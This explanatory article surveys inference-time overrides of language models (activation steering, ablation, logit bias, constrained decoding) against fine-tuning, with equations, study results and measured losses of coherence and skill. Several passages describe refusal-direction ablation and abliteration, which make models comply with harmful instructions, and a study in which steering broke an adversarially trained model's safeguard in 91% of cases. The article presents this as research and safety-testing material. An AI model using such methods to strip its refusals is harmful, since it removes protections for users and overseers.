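# Side Effects of Overriding a Language Model's Behavior at Inference Time Instead of Training It

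## What is an inference-time override, and what counts as a side effect?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers who want a model to behave differently, such as by flattering users less or answering only in a fixed format, can train it further. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its computation. Developers can also leave the weights alone and interfere with the computation during inference, which is when the finished model runs. An inference-time override, or simply an override, is a change during inference that forces or suppresses a behavior without gradient training, the procedure that adjusts weights in small steps to improve a model's score on examples.

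Either way, the model may do something else in addition to what the developer wanted. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, mention earlier work in which pushing a model toward concise answers also made it seem less expert. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether overrides cause more side effects than training does, and most of the systematic measurements date from 2025 and 2026.

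### One token's path through the model

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a long series of similar layers. Suppose a transformer has to continue the words "The food was". It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that served in some of the early experiments). This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the rest of the journey as a series of additions: each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Within a layer, an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a second module, the multilayer perceptron, processes each token separately. If fₗ stands for everything that layer l computes, then

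xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so a developer who adds another vector halfway through the model does the same kind of operation as a layer. Every later layer then works on the sum.

After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary held only "good" with a logit of 2, "fine" with 1 and "awful" with 0, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

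### Where each override acts

Activation steering works on the residual stream. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the vector h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behavior. The simplest recipe for v is subtraction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations (the vectors inside the model) at one layer, and took the difference. With that difference added, the model continued the phrase "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

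A single pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector, so later work averages over many. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote out each of many multiple-choice questions twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behavior and once with the letter that shows its opposite. They recorded the activations at the letter, subtracted one from the other and took the mean over all pairs. Since the question is the same both times, its topic cancels out. Other studies do without the pairing and simply subtract one group's average from the other's:

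v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ are activations on text that shows the behavior and h⁻ are activations on text that does not.

Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much larger set of parts, under a penalty that keeps most parts inactive at any moment. Each part corresponds to a direction in the activations, called an SAE feature. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automated pipeline then labels the features in plain language, so a developer can look up a suitable label and steer with that feature's direction. Because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, steering with a feature labeled "politeness" isn't guaranteed to make answers polite.

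Steering strengths are not comparable across studies. Panickssery's group multiplied an unscaled average difference by numbers such as 1 or 2. Li's group measured strength in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction and chose values of 15 to 20. They also added the vector inside 48 selected attention heads (the parallel units of the attention modules) instead of to the whole stream. Studies also differ in which tokens they steer. Panickssery's group added the vector only after the user's prompt, while Ong and colleagues added it at every token of the prompt and answer.

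Ablation removes something instead of adding it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, define the operation as a projection:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

Ablation removes a vector's component along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Steering shifts every input by the same amount, whereas the amount ablation removes depends on the size of that component. In refusal-direction ablation, v is a direction associated with declining requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

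The remaining overrides leave the layers alone and act at the output. A logit bias adds a fixed amount to the scores of chosen tokens at every step:

z′ = z + b

Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any token whose logit is unchanged by e², about 7.4. In the restaurant example, "awful" would rise from 9% to 42%. Developers mostly set such biases by hand, for a few words. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead learn one bias vector for the vocabulary from sampled answers and rewards, without access to the model's weights or gradients. The same vector applies in every context, so it favors "awful" as much in a recipe as in a review.

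Constrained decoding blocks tokens outright. At each step, software works out which tokens could come next without breaking a grammar or a JSON schema (a template for structured data). It gives those tokens a mask value mᵢ of 1 and all others 0, and rescales what is left so that the probabilities again sum to one:

p′ᵢ = mᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼpⱼ

If the format ruled out "good", "fine" would rise to 73% and "awful" to 27%. Their ratio at that step stays the same, but the mask can still distort the answer as a whole. In a related method, called prefill, the developer writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Prefilling changes no formula, but the model processes the forced words exactly as it would process words it had sampled.

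### Fine-tuning and prompting

The main alternative is fine-tuning: further training on chosen examples, which turns a weight matrix W into W + ΔW. In full fine-tuning, every entry of ΔW can move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the correction to a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory use on the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, with quality on par with or better than full fine-tuning. Once BA is added to W, the model runs as fast as before.

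In prompting, the developer writes an instruction, which changes the model's input but not its weights or computation. Prompting serves as the baseline because it takes almost no effort, and there is little reason to use an override that does worse. When Wu's group tried to work hundreds of concepts into the answers of two models, prompting beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second. However, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompts lack an explicit control for the strength of the behavior.

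Some methods share features of both overriding and training. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) studies models that have undergone abliteration, which permanently deletes the refusal direction from their weights. Abliteration changes the weights, as fine-tuning does, but involves no training on examples. It amounts to applying the projection above once to the weights instead of anew for every token, so it fits better among the overrides. Truthfulness steering also has a permanent form. Li and colleagues point out that their added vector is constant, so a developer can write it into the model's bias terms (the fixed numbers that a layer adds to its output). Training produces learned steering vectors, with gradient descent finding v while the model's own weights stay frozen, but researchers generally count them as steering.

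### Telling a side effect from the target effect

The target effect of an intervention is the change in behavior that the developer wants. A side effect is any other change in behavior, relative to the same model without the intervention. For a behavior or skill k with score M,

side effect on k = M(k, with intervention) − M(k, without)

on the same prompts. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, show why one score cannot cover both effects. They imagine a request for a short restaurant review, and an output that repeats "food" and "wonderful" among stray symbols. The output leans the right way, toward praise, and is useless as a review. Their analysis therefore separates preference, the lean toward the target, from utility, the ability to write something coherent and on task.

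The comparison with the unmodified model matters because every model has its own habits. Fafuła's experiment isolates the effect of the edit well. Two ordinary models and their abliterated versions predicted whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, making 21,600 predictions in all from identical frozen prompts. The ordinary models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove, and any gap between an abliterated model and its original was a side effect. In the first run, however, one abliterated model came with an outdated chat template, the file that formats messages before they reach the model, and this garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. Without such a check, a formatting error can be mistaken for a side effect.

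Chance can also look like a side effect, because tokens are sampled at random and even an unmodified model's answers vary between runs. Ong's group generated 20 answers per prompt (four at each of five steering strengths), had another language model score every answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviors, and kept only changes that passed a statistical test. The smallest change this design could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points.

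Even a real change may not come from the chosen direction, since any push of that size might disrupt the network. Researchers therefore steer with a random vector as a control. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points, while the statistically significant side effects of real steering vectors had a median of 0.20 to 0.25. Li's group had earlier tested LLaMA-7B, which gave answers both true and informative 30.5% of the time without intervention, 31.2% with a random direction and 42.3% with the best truthfulness direction. The truthfulness direction also raised the model's prediction error on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41, while the random direction raised it only to 2.19. That comparison is a little loose, because pushes of the same strength in standard deviations can have different lengths. Yang and colleagues use a stricter control. They shuffle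 the labels on the training examples before subtracting the averages, which gives a vector built from the same data that doesn't represent the concept.

Even with good controls, the size of the reported side effect depends on what researchers measure and how they combine the results. Besides the target behavior, Wu's benchmark measures only fluency and relevance to the instruction. Yang's group tracks eleven side-effect scores, including mathematics, social bias and refusals, and averages the signed losses, so a gain on one test can cancel a loss on another. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, use the term entanglement for unintended change on any safety-related measure other than the target. They square the changes, average them and take the square root, so gains and losses both increase the total. A model that gains ten points on one test and loses ten on another has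 an average loss of zero by Yang's method and an entanglement of ten by Siu's. Entanglement is the better measure for a developer who wants only the target behavior to change, though it does not show whether the model got better or worse.

### Origins, appeal and worries

Turner's group traces the idea of steering a model's activations to work from 2020 that used a separate classifier to push them toward, for example, a chosen topic. Most methods now in use date from 2023. Li's group published inference-time intervention in June, Turner's group published activation addition in August, and Zou's group published representation engineering in October. Representation engineering treats reading and controlling directions in a model's activations as one field. In December, Panickssery's group published contrastive activation addition, an averaged version of activation addition. Research identifying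 a single refusal direction came in 2024, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal correspond to distinct directions.

Much of the appeal of an override is practical. Panickssery's group made a steering vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. That is a modest saving for a model that small. Li's group needed as few as 40 labeled samples. Switching an override off restores the original model exactly, and setting α to any value adjusts the override's strength. LoRA shares some of these advantages. Its correction can stay in a separate file, and Xu and colleagues scale it with a multiplier, just as they do a steering vector.

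The first concern is coherence, meaning how fluent, on topic and free of repetition the output is. Panickssery and colleagues used small multipliers because both GPT-4 and human readers judged answers to be worse with larger ones. The second concern is that an override may fail on some inputs without warning. A steering vector is an average over examples, so it may not work on a new prompt. Panickssery and colleagues noted that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviors or prompts. The third concern is self-reports, meaning a model's descriptions of its own states, confidence or habits. A model can refer to a prompt because the prompt is part of the text it processes. A steering vector adds no words to that text, so a steered model that is asked how it tends to answer may describe its behavior before steering.

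## How does an override differ from fine-tuning inside the model?

Fine-tuning edits a model's weights and steering edits its activations, but weights affect the model's output only through the activations they produce. In principle, a developer could record how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original model's on some input, then add that difference to the original's activations. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, call this hypothetical addition an oracle, and it matches the fine-tuned model's activations exactly. A flexible enough change to the activations can therefore do whatever fine-tuning does. Ordinary steering is far less flexible, because it adds the same vector to the activations for every input.

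### One equation for both

Much of a transformer's work consists of affine steps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant: Wh + b. Xu and colleagues write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as changes to one such step:

output = (W + αΔW)h + (b + αΔb)

The output then moves by α(ΔWh + Δb). Fine-tuning can change both the matrix and the constant. LoRA usually leaves the constant unchanged and sets ΔW to BA. In steering, ΔW is zero and Δb is the steering vector v.

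| Method | Change in the output | Adjustable numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | α(ΔWh + Δb) | about 16.8 million |
| LoRA with r = 8 | αBAh | about 65,000 |
| Steering | αv | 4,096 |

The input h appears in the first two rows and is missing from the third. A two-dimensional example shows what follows from this. Let α = 1 and

ΔW = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

The weight change moves the input (1, 0) by (2, 0) and leaves the input (0, 1) unchanged. The steering vector (2, 0) moves both inputs by (2, 0). If (1, 0) stood for a request for feedback on a poem and (0, 1) for a question about train times, the weight change would affect only the poem request, while the steering vector would affect both.

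This is only one step in one layer, and the later layers are not affine, so they can turn a constant shift into an effect that depends on the input. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. They added the same vector every time, at the last token before the answer, and the model still behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what later attention modules match, and that a match occurs only when the trigger is present.

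Fine-tuning can also learn a simpler change than its formula allows. Wang's group used LoRA on a single layer to teach the model, for instance, always to take the riskier of two options. They measured the vector that LoRA added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors lay along almost the same line, so LoRA had learned something close to a steering vector. On every task without a trigger, vectors that the group trained directly did as well as LoRA or better. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reports that a single vector recovered behavior that LoRA had taught. A constant vector should do best in narrow tasks like these, where there is only one disposition or fact to learn.

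### Letting the input set the strength

Gated steering keeps the direction fixed and lets the strength vary. Some designs use a simple switch that decides whether to steer a given input. Others, as *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes, scale the push by how far an activation lies from the boundary between wanted and unwanted behavior. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, make the strength a linear function of the activation itself:

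h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

Here d is the steering direction, and c and c₀ are learned. Multiplying out gives

h′ = (I + dcᵀ)h + c₀d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The product dcᵀ is a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of LoRA correction, and c₀d is an ordinary steering vector. With d = (1, 0), c = (2, 0) and c₀ = 0, gated steering reproduces the weight change in the example above exactly. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same identification from the other side, for image generators: a rank-one LoRA is a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

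Hsu's group tested the gate by steering four models toward 11 behaviors, using ten example answers for each. On Qwen2.5-7B, average success rose from 65% with a fixed strength to 87% with a gate. The gain was small for shifting sentiment (86% to 88%, averaged over the models) and large for step-by-step mathematics (42% to 76%). Over ten of the tasks, the gate also outperformed a rank-one LoRA on three of the models, but LoRA did better on the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B.

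Gradient descent learns the gate from example answers, so it is debatable whether gated steering still counts as an override. In a control that Hsu and colleagues ran on Qwen, even random directions reached 72% with a gate, against 32% at a fixed strength, so much of the effect came from the small trained gate and not from the concept direction. The steering directions were still better at detecting whether a prompt contained the relevant concept, with an average accuracy of 96% across Qwen's layers. The directions through which LoRA changed the behavior were right 71% of the time, barely better than random ones at 66%.

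### Preference and utility

If all these methods are versions of one equation, their effects should vary with strength in similar ways. To test this, Xu's group put numbers on preference and utility. For each prompt they took two matched answers, one that shows the target concept (A₊) and one that shows its opposite (A₋), and computed the probability that the model would write each. They assume that each probability is a product of two independent parts: the chance of a valid answer at all, and the chance that a valid answer leans one way. The shared part cancels in a ratio, which leaves

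preference log-odds = ln [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

The sum of the two probabilities gives the other measure:

utility log-odds = ln [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 2% (real values are far smaller). Its preference is 0 and its utility is −3.2. If mild steering changes the probabilities to 3.6% and 0.4%, preference rises to 2.2 and utility stays at −3.2. If strong steering changes them to 0.09% and 0.01%, preference is still 2.2, but utility drops to −6.9 because the model now gives 99.9% of its probability to other text. The definition is somewhat harsh, since a good third answer also counts as other text.

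Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight updates in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. With all three methods, preference rose nearly linearly at first, then bent and leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction. This decline also occurred with weight updates, so it is not specific to editing activations. However, the comparison depends on multiplying a trained update by increasingly large values of α, whereas developers normally run a fine-tuned model at α = 1.

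How a steering vector is obtained seems to matter more than the fact that it is a vector. On a 0-to-2 scale combining concept, instruction-following and fluency, a vector computed by subtracting averages scored 1.06 on Gemma. A vector trained on examples scored 1.45, the same as a direct weight update with the same training objective, and LoRA scored 1.52. On Qwen, the trained vector scored higher than both the weight update and LoRA. So part of the gap that people attribute to steering versus fine-tuning comes from computing the vector from averages instead of training it.

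### The equivalence for small changes

Adila's group extend the comparison from a single affine step to the multilayer perceptron, which has a nonlinear function φ between two weight matrices: y = W₂φ(W₁h). If a developer moves the input by a small amount Δh, the output moves by approximately

W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ W₁Δh]

where φ′ is the slope of φ and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If training changes the weights slightly instead, the output moves by approximately

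W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ ΔW₁h] + ΔW₂φ(W₁h)

The bracketed terms are equal whenever W₁Δh equals ΔW₁h. The last term has no counterpart under steering, so steering before the perceptron cannot reproduce the effect of changing its second matrix. Adila and colleagues therefore intervene after the perceptron, once its output is added back to the residual stream.

At that location, their method came on average within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on six reasoning benchmarks while training 0.04% as many parameters. They call the method steering, but it is mostly a small trained network whose push depends on the input. Plain constant vectors, which they trained separately for each layer, fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short of fine-tuning. That gap is a useful estimate of how much accuracy is lost by keeping the push constant on tasks broader than a preference for risk, and it is surprisingly small.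 The worst case was a task with long nested lists of operations, on which Qwen 3 4B scored 65% with constant vectors and 77% with fine-tuning.

Even in theory, the match between steering and fine-tuning is incomplete. Changing the perceptron's output weights alters only what the layer adds to the residual stream. A linear adapter placed after that addition acts on the sum of the layer's output and what the stream already held, so it generally cannot adjust one without the other. The equivalence also holds only for small changes. The formulas omit terms that grow with the square of the steering strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the error. The group warns that the equivalence may fail for large interventions, and did not study side effects broadly.

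### Activations that no prompt produces

Prompting also acts through activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) represents a prompt's influence as a vector added at each token of the answer, though the vector depends in complicated ways on the prompt, the question and the text so far. But Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, almost surely, no prompt, however odd, puts the model into the same state as a given steering vector.

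The argument by Mishra's group relies on counting. A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token position, and these activations are scattered points in a continuous space. To imitate a prompt, steering would have to move one of these points exactly onto another. Take any two prompts, and let g be the squared distance between the steered activation on one and the natural activation on the other. As a function of the model's weights, g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. Mishra's group rule out the first case by constructing a setting of the weights for which g isn't zero.

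The proof assumes a smooth function φ, weights that start out random and are trained for a finite number of steps, and exact arithmetic. It covers random vectors and differences of averages over at least two examples per side. An adversary could design a vector that matches another prompt's activation at one token, but the match almost surely fails at the next. Real computers round numbers, but a model with coarse 4-bit weights behaved the same way in the group's tests.

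Those tests used three models, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations worked perfectly on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When Mishra and colleagues forced it to pick the nearest tokens anyway, it mostly returned the original prompt, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering. They also tried long prompts that weaken refusals without steering. As these prompts became more effective, the activations moved further from the steered ones. This is weaker evidence, since a long prompt changes activations for many reasons.

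The theorem gives no reason to think that putting a model into a state no prompt can reach does any harm. It applies even to a steering vector at a millionth of its usual strength, which would hardly change a word of the output. Nearly all of the space lies between the points that prompts can reach, so a steered state can miss every one of them and still be very close to one. Mishra's group leaves such near-matches for future work. The theorem also doesn't distinguish steering from fine-tuning. Prompts to a fine-tuned model produce that model's activations by definition, and the proof doesn't cover whether prompts could also have produced them in the original model.

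Different internal states can also lead to the same behavior. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an algorithm searched for text that produced a target behavior in Gemma-2-2B when appended to a prompt. The researchers then measured how each text shifted the activations and added the average shift as a steering vector, without the text. This worked on 80% of 30 prompts at the better of two strengths. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves a narrower correspondence. For some activations, adding one vector exactly matches the effect of an extra prompt token on an attention module's output, and for others the error is bounded.

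The theorem matters more in practice for safety testing. Mishra and colleagues argue that users who can only type prompts may be unable to break a safeguard that steering can break. One model they tested, which had gone through special adversarial training, resisted a text-based attack every time, but steering succeeded in 91% of cases.

### Does steering recreate a natural state?

Steering could still work by putting the model into roughly the state it would reach on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this with a Qwen model that turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and a Llama model that translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new word. A shuffled version paired the same answers with the wrong words, which destroyed the pattern. The natural change,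 without steering, is the difference between the last token's activations on the original and shuffled prompts.

If steering restores the natural state, copying the correct prompt's activation into the shuffled run should work too. As a reference, the researchers copied it at the chosen layer and every later one, and the models preferred the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Copying it at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2% of that effect, while the steering vector produced 54% of it in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But the vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When the researchers shrank it to natural size, its effect also fell below 2%.

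The direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did almost nothing or made the results worse. In Qwen, three other structured directions, including a steering vector for a different task, worked slightly better than the intended one. In some models, then, a very large push may succeed without representing the task specifically.

Activation edits can work like states the model produces itself, though. Shih's group fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each one. They then altered the activation at one written state, within just 16 dimensions, and left the visible text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. A steering vector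 also produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in those 16 dimensions.

The ratios of 77 and 26 may not be typical. They come from one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. In contrastive activation addition, the unscaled vectors can't be longer than the average paired difference, so at a multiplier of 1 their size is natural, even if the software adds them at many tokens. Other methods need much larger vectors. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation it modifies. At that size, the equivalence for small changes gives little assurance that steering acts like fine-tuning.

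### The activation manifold

According to the activation-manifold hypothesis, a model's activations on ordinary inputs stay on or near a manifold, a smooth shape with few dimensions inside a larger space, like the surface of the Earth in three-dimensional space. The hypothesis also holds that the later layers have learned to process only activations in that region. A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, so if the manifold is curved, a large enough push would take the activation outside the region those layers can process.

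Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain their curves. They assume that the later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold, and describe the decline with a factor

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which the line meets the manifold, and L and p determine how quickly D shrinks. Apart from constants, utility is proportional to D, and preference is proportional to αD. Take α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1. At strength 1, D is 0.8 and αD is 0.8. At strength 4, D is down to 0.2, but αD is again 0.8. Four times the strength has bought no additional preference and has cost three quarters of the utility factor.

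Curves of this form fit the measurements closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings. This is only limited support for the account, because the formula has several adjustable parameters on each side of zero and would fit many smooth curves. The account also treats weight updates and vectors alike, since both change activations. However, training discourages weight updates that make the example answers unlikely, because they raise the training loss, while a vector computed by subtracting averages isn't checked this way.

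In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The days of the week formed a loop in the right order. The model's output probabilities also formed a loop in that order, because the model gave most of its remaining probability to neighboring days. Distances along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99.

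They then compared two ways of moving an activation from one day to another. Linear steering takes the straight line between the two averages:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

As t goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves from h₀ to h₁. Manifold steering follows the loop instead. It converts both endpoints into positions u₀ and u₁ along the curve, moves between those positions, and uses the curve's formula s to convert the result back into an activation:

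h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

If the days of the week lay on a perfect circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the center, far from any day. Under linear steering, which follows the straight line, the model's answers jumped between days that are not adjacent, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. Under manifold steering, which follows the curve, probability shifted smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the output distributions along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural ones than those along the straight line. When the researchers searched for activations that would produce natural outputs, the activations they found also followed the curve more closely than the straight line did.

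This is better evidence for the hypothesis than a good curve fit, since the two methods share their endpoints and differ only in the path between them. It also suggests that a better path would avoid some of the side effects of steering in a straight line. Other work from 2026 tries to keep steered activations near the manifold in more general settings. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold from activations without labels, and *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* uses a second network to move steered activations back toward typical ones. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), curved paths helped most where the manifold was most curved. However, Wurgaft's group tested weekdays and ages, which have a known order, and measured only the next token. They list refusal and flattery among the behaviors still to be tested, whose shapes are not known in advance.

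## How much coherence and skill does steering cost?

Curved paths work for weekdays, but most steering still moves activations in a straight line, which can make a model less fluent and less capable. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far and found that no steering method produced a larger target effect than a written prompt without also producing larger side effects. These side effects depend strongly on steering strength. At low strengths, some steered models scored slightly better than unsteered ones on tests unrelated to the target.

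### How text degrades as strength rises

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how strongly a model can be steered before its abilities suffer. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. They tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Accuracy stayed roughly level between about −5 and 5. Outside that range it fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable. The researchers were surprised that the usable range was about the same for all 29 features.

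Even within that range, steering had other side effects. Raising the strength of a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. But features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested, with little loss of accuracy. These tests were all multiple-choice, so they could not measure whether the model's written answers got worse.

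In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including talking like a pirate, being extraverted, deceiving people and impersonating Marie Curie. Another model graded the written answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, with steering strengths from 1 to 20, so they may overstate how much coherence and relevance are lost at a well-chosen strength.

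Coherence and relevance fell steadily as steering strength rose. The target trait first grew and then faded, presumably because a garbled answer can't express much. Results also varied with the type of behavior. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on the trait itself, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. For public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's tone but cannot supply facts about someone's life. In a test with a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed, so some of the damage probably comes from noise in the vector.

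The mildest failure is drift, in which the text stays readable but strays from the request. When Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) steered Gemma-2-9B with a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. With a "poster" feature, a concert review kept mentioning posters where it should have mentioned music. With a "training" feature, a request for a house drawn in text characters produced a shape filled with the word "hypertrophy". These examples come from different features, so they illustrate types of failure rather than a fixed sequence.

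Repetition is common enough to distort measurements. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used three steering methods to add 60 concepts to answers to simple requests such as "Tell a story". They tested four models, each with and without instruction tuning (training to follow requests). Whenever steering succeeded, fluency and relevance dropped considerably, partly because the models repeated themselves.

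Researchers often check fluency with perplexity, which measures how poorly a second model predicts the text. Repeated words are easy to predict, so a model stuck repeating itself can look fluent. Macocco's group found that fluency ratings were better matched by a simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. For example, "The food was good good good" scores 4/6. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) lists both repetition and inflated perplexity as symptoms of strong steering, so perplexity can evidently move in either direction. It attributes both symptoms to activations drifting out of their natural range.

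At still higher strengths the text turns into nonsense, and the gap between a usable strength and one that ruins the text can be small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports on steering Qwen3.5-27B at 16 layers at once. At strength 1, all 313 answers scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence. At strength 3 only 63 did, and the mean score was 26. At strength 5 only four did, and the mean was 4.

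### AxBench and the case for sparse autoencoders

A fair comparison between methods has to give each one a sensible strength and penalize it for ruining the text. AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, does both. For each of 500 concepts, a steered model answers ten everyday instructions, and a judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The three scores are combined in a harmonic mean:

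overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen graded the Beijing guide by the same rules and gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance, so its overall score was zero. Wu's group tried 14 strengths per concept, picked the best one on half of the instructions and reported its result on the other half.

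Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, prompting scored 0.89, LoRA 0.62, the best learned steering vectors 0.54, vectors made by subtracting averages 0.24, and SAE features 0.17. For every steering method, relevance fell with each increase in strength. Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 with 2 billion parameters to 1.07 with 9 billion, while LoRA's fell slightly.

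Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the SAE features did badly because their labels were poor. To find better labels, they ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and checked which features were active on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums, these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score.

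This partly restores the case for SAE features, but the comparison favors them. The new labels were simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher with them. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, so the near-tie may partly reflect an easier task. Prompting remained ahead, and the same approach steered Llama-3.1-8B poorly. The judge also made mistakes against the features, such as giving a "Spain" feature no credit for the concept when the model wrote a Spanish comment in code. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

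### SteerScope

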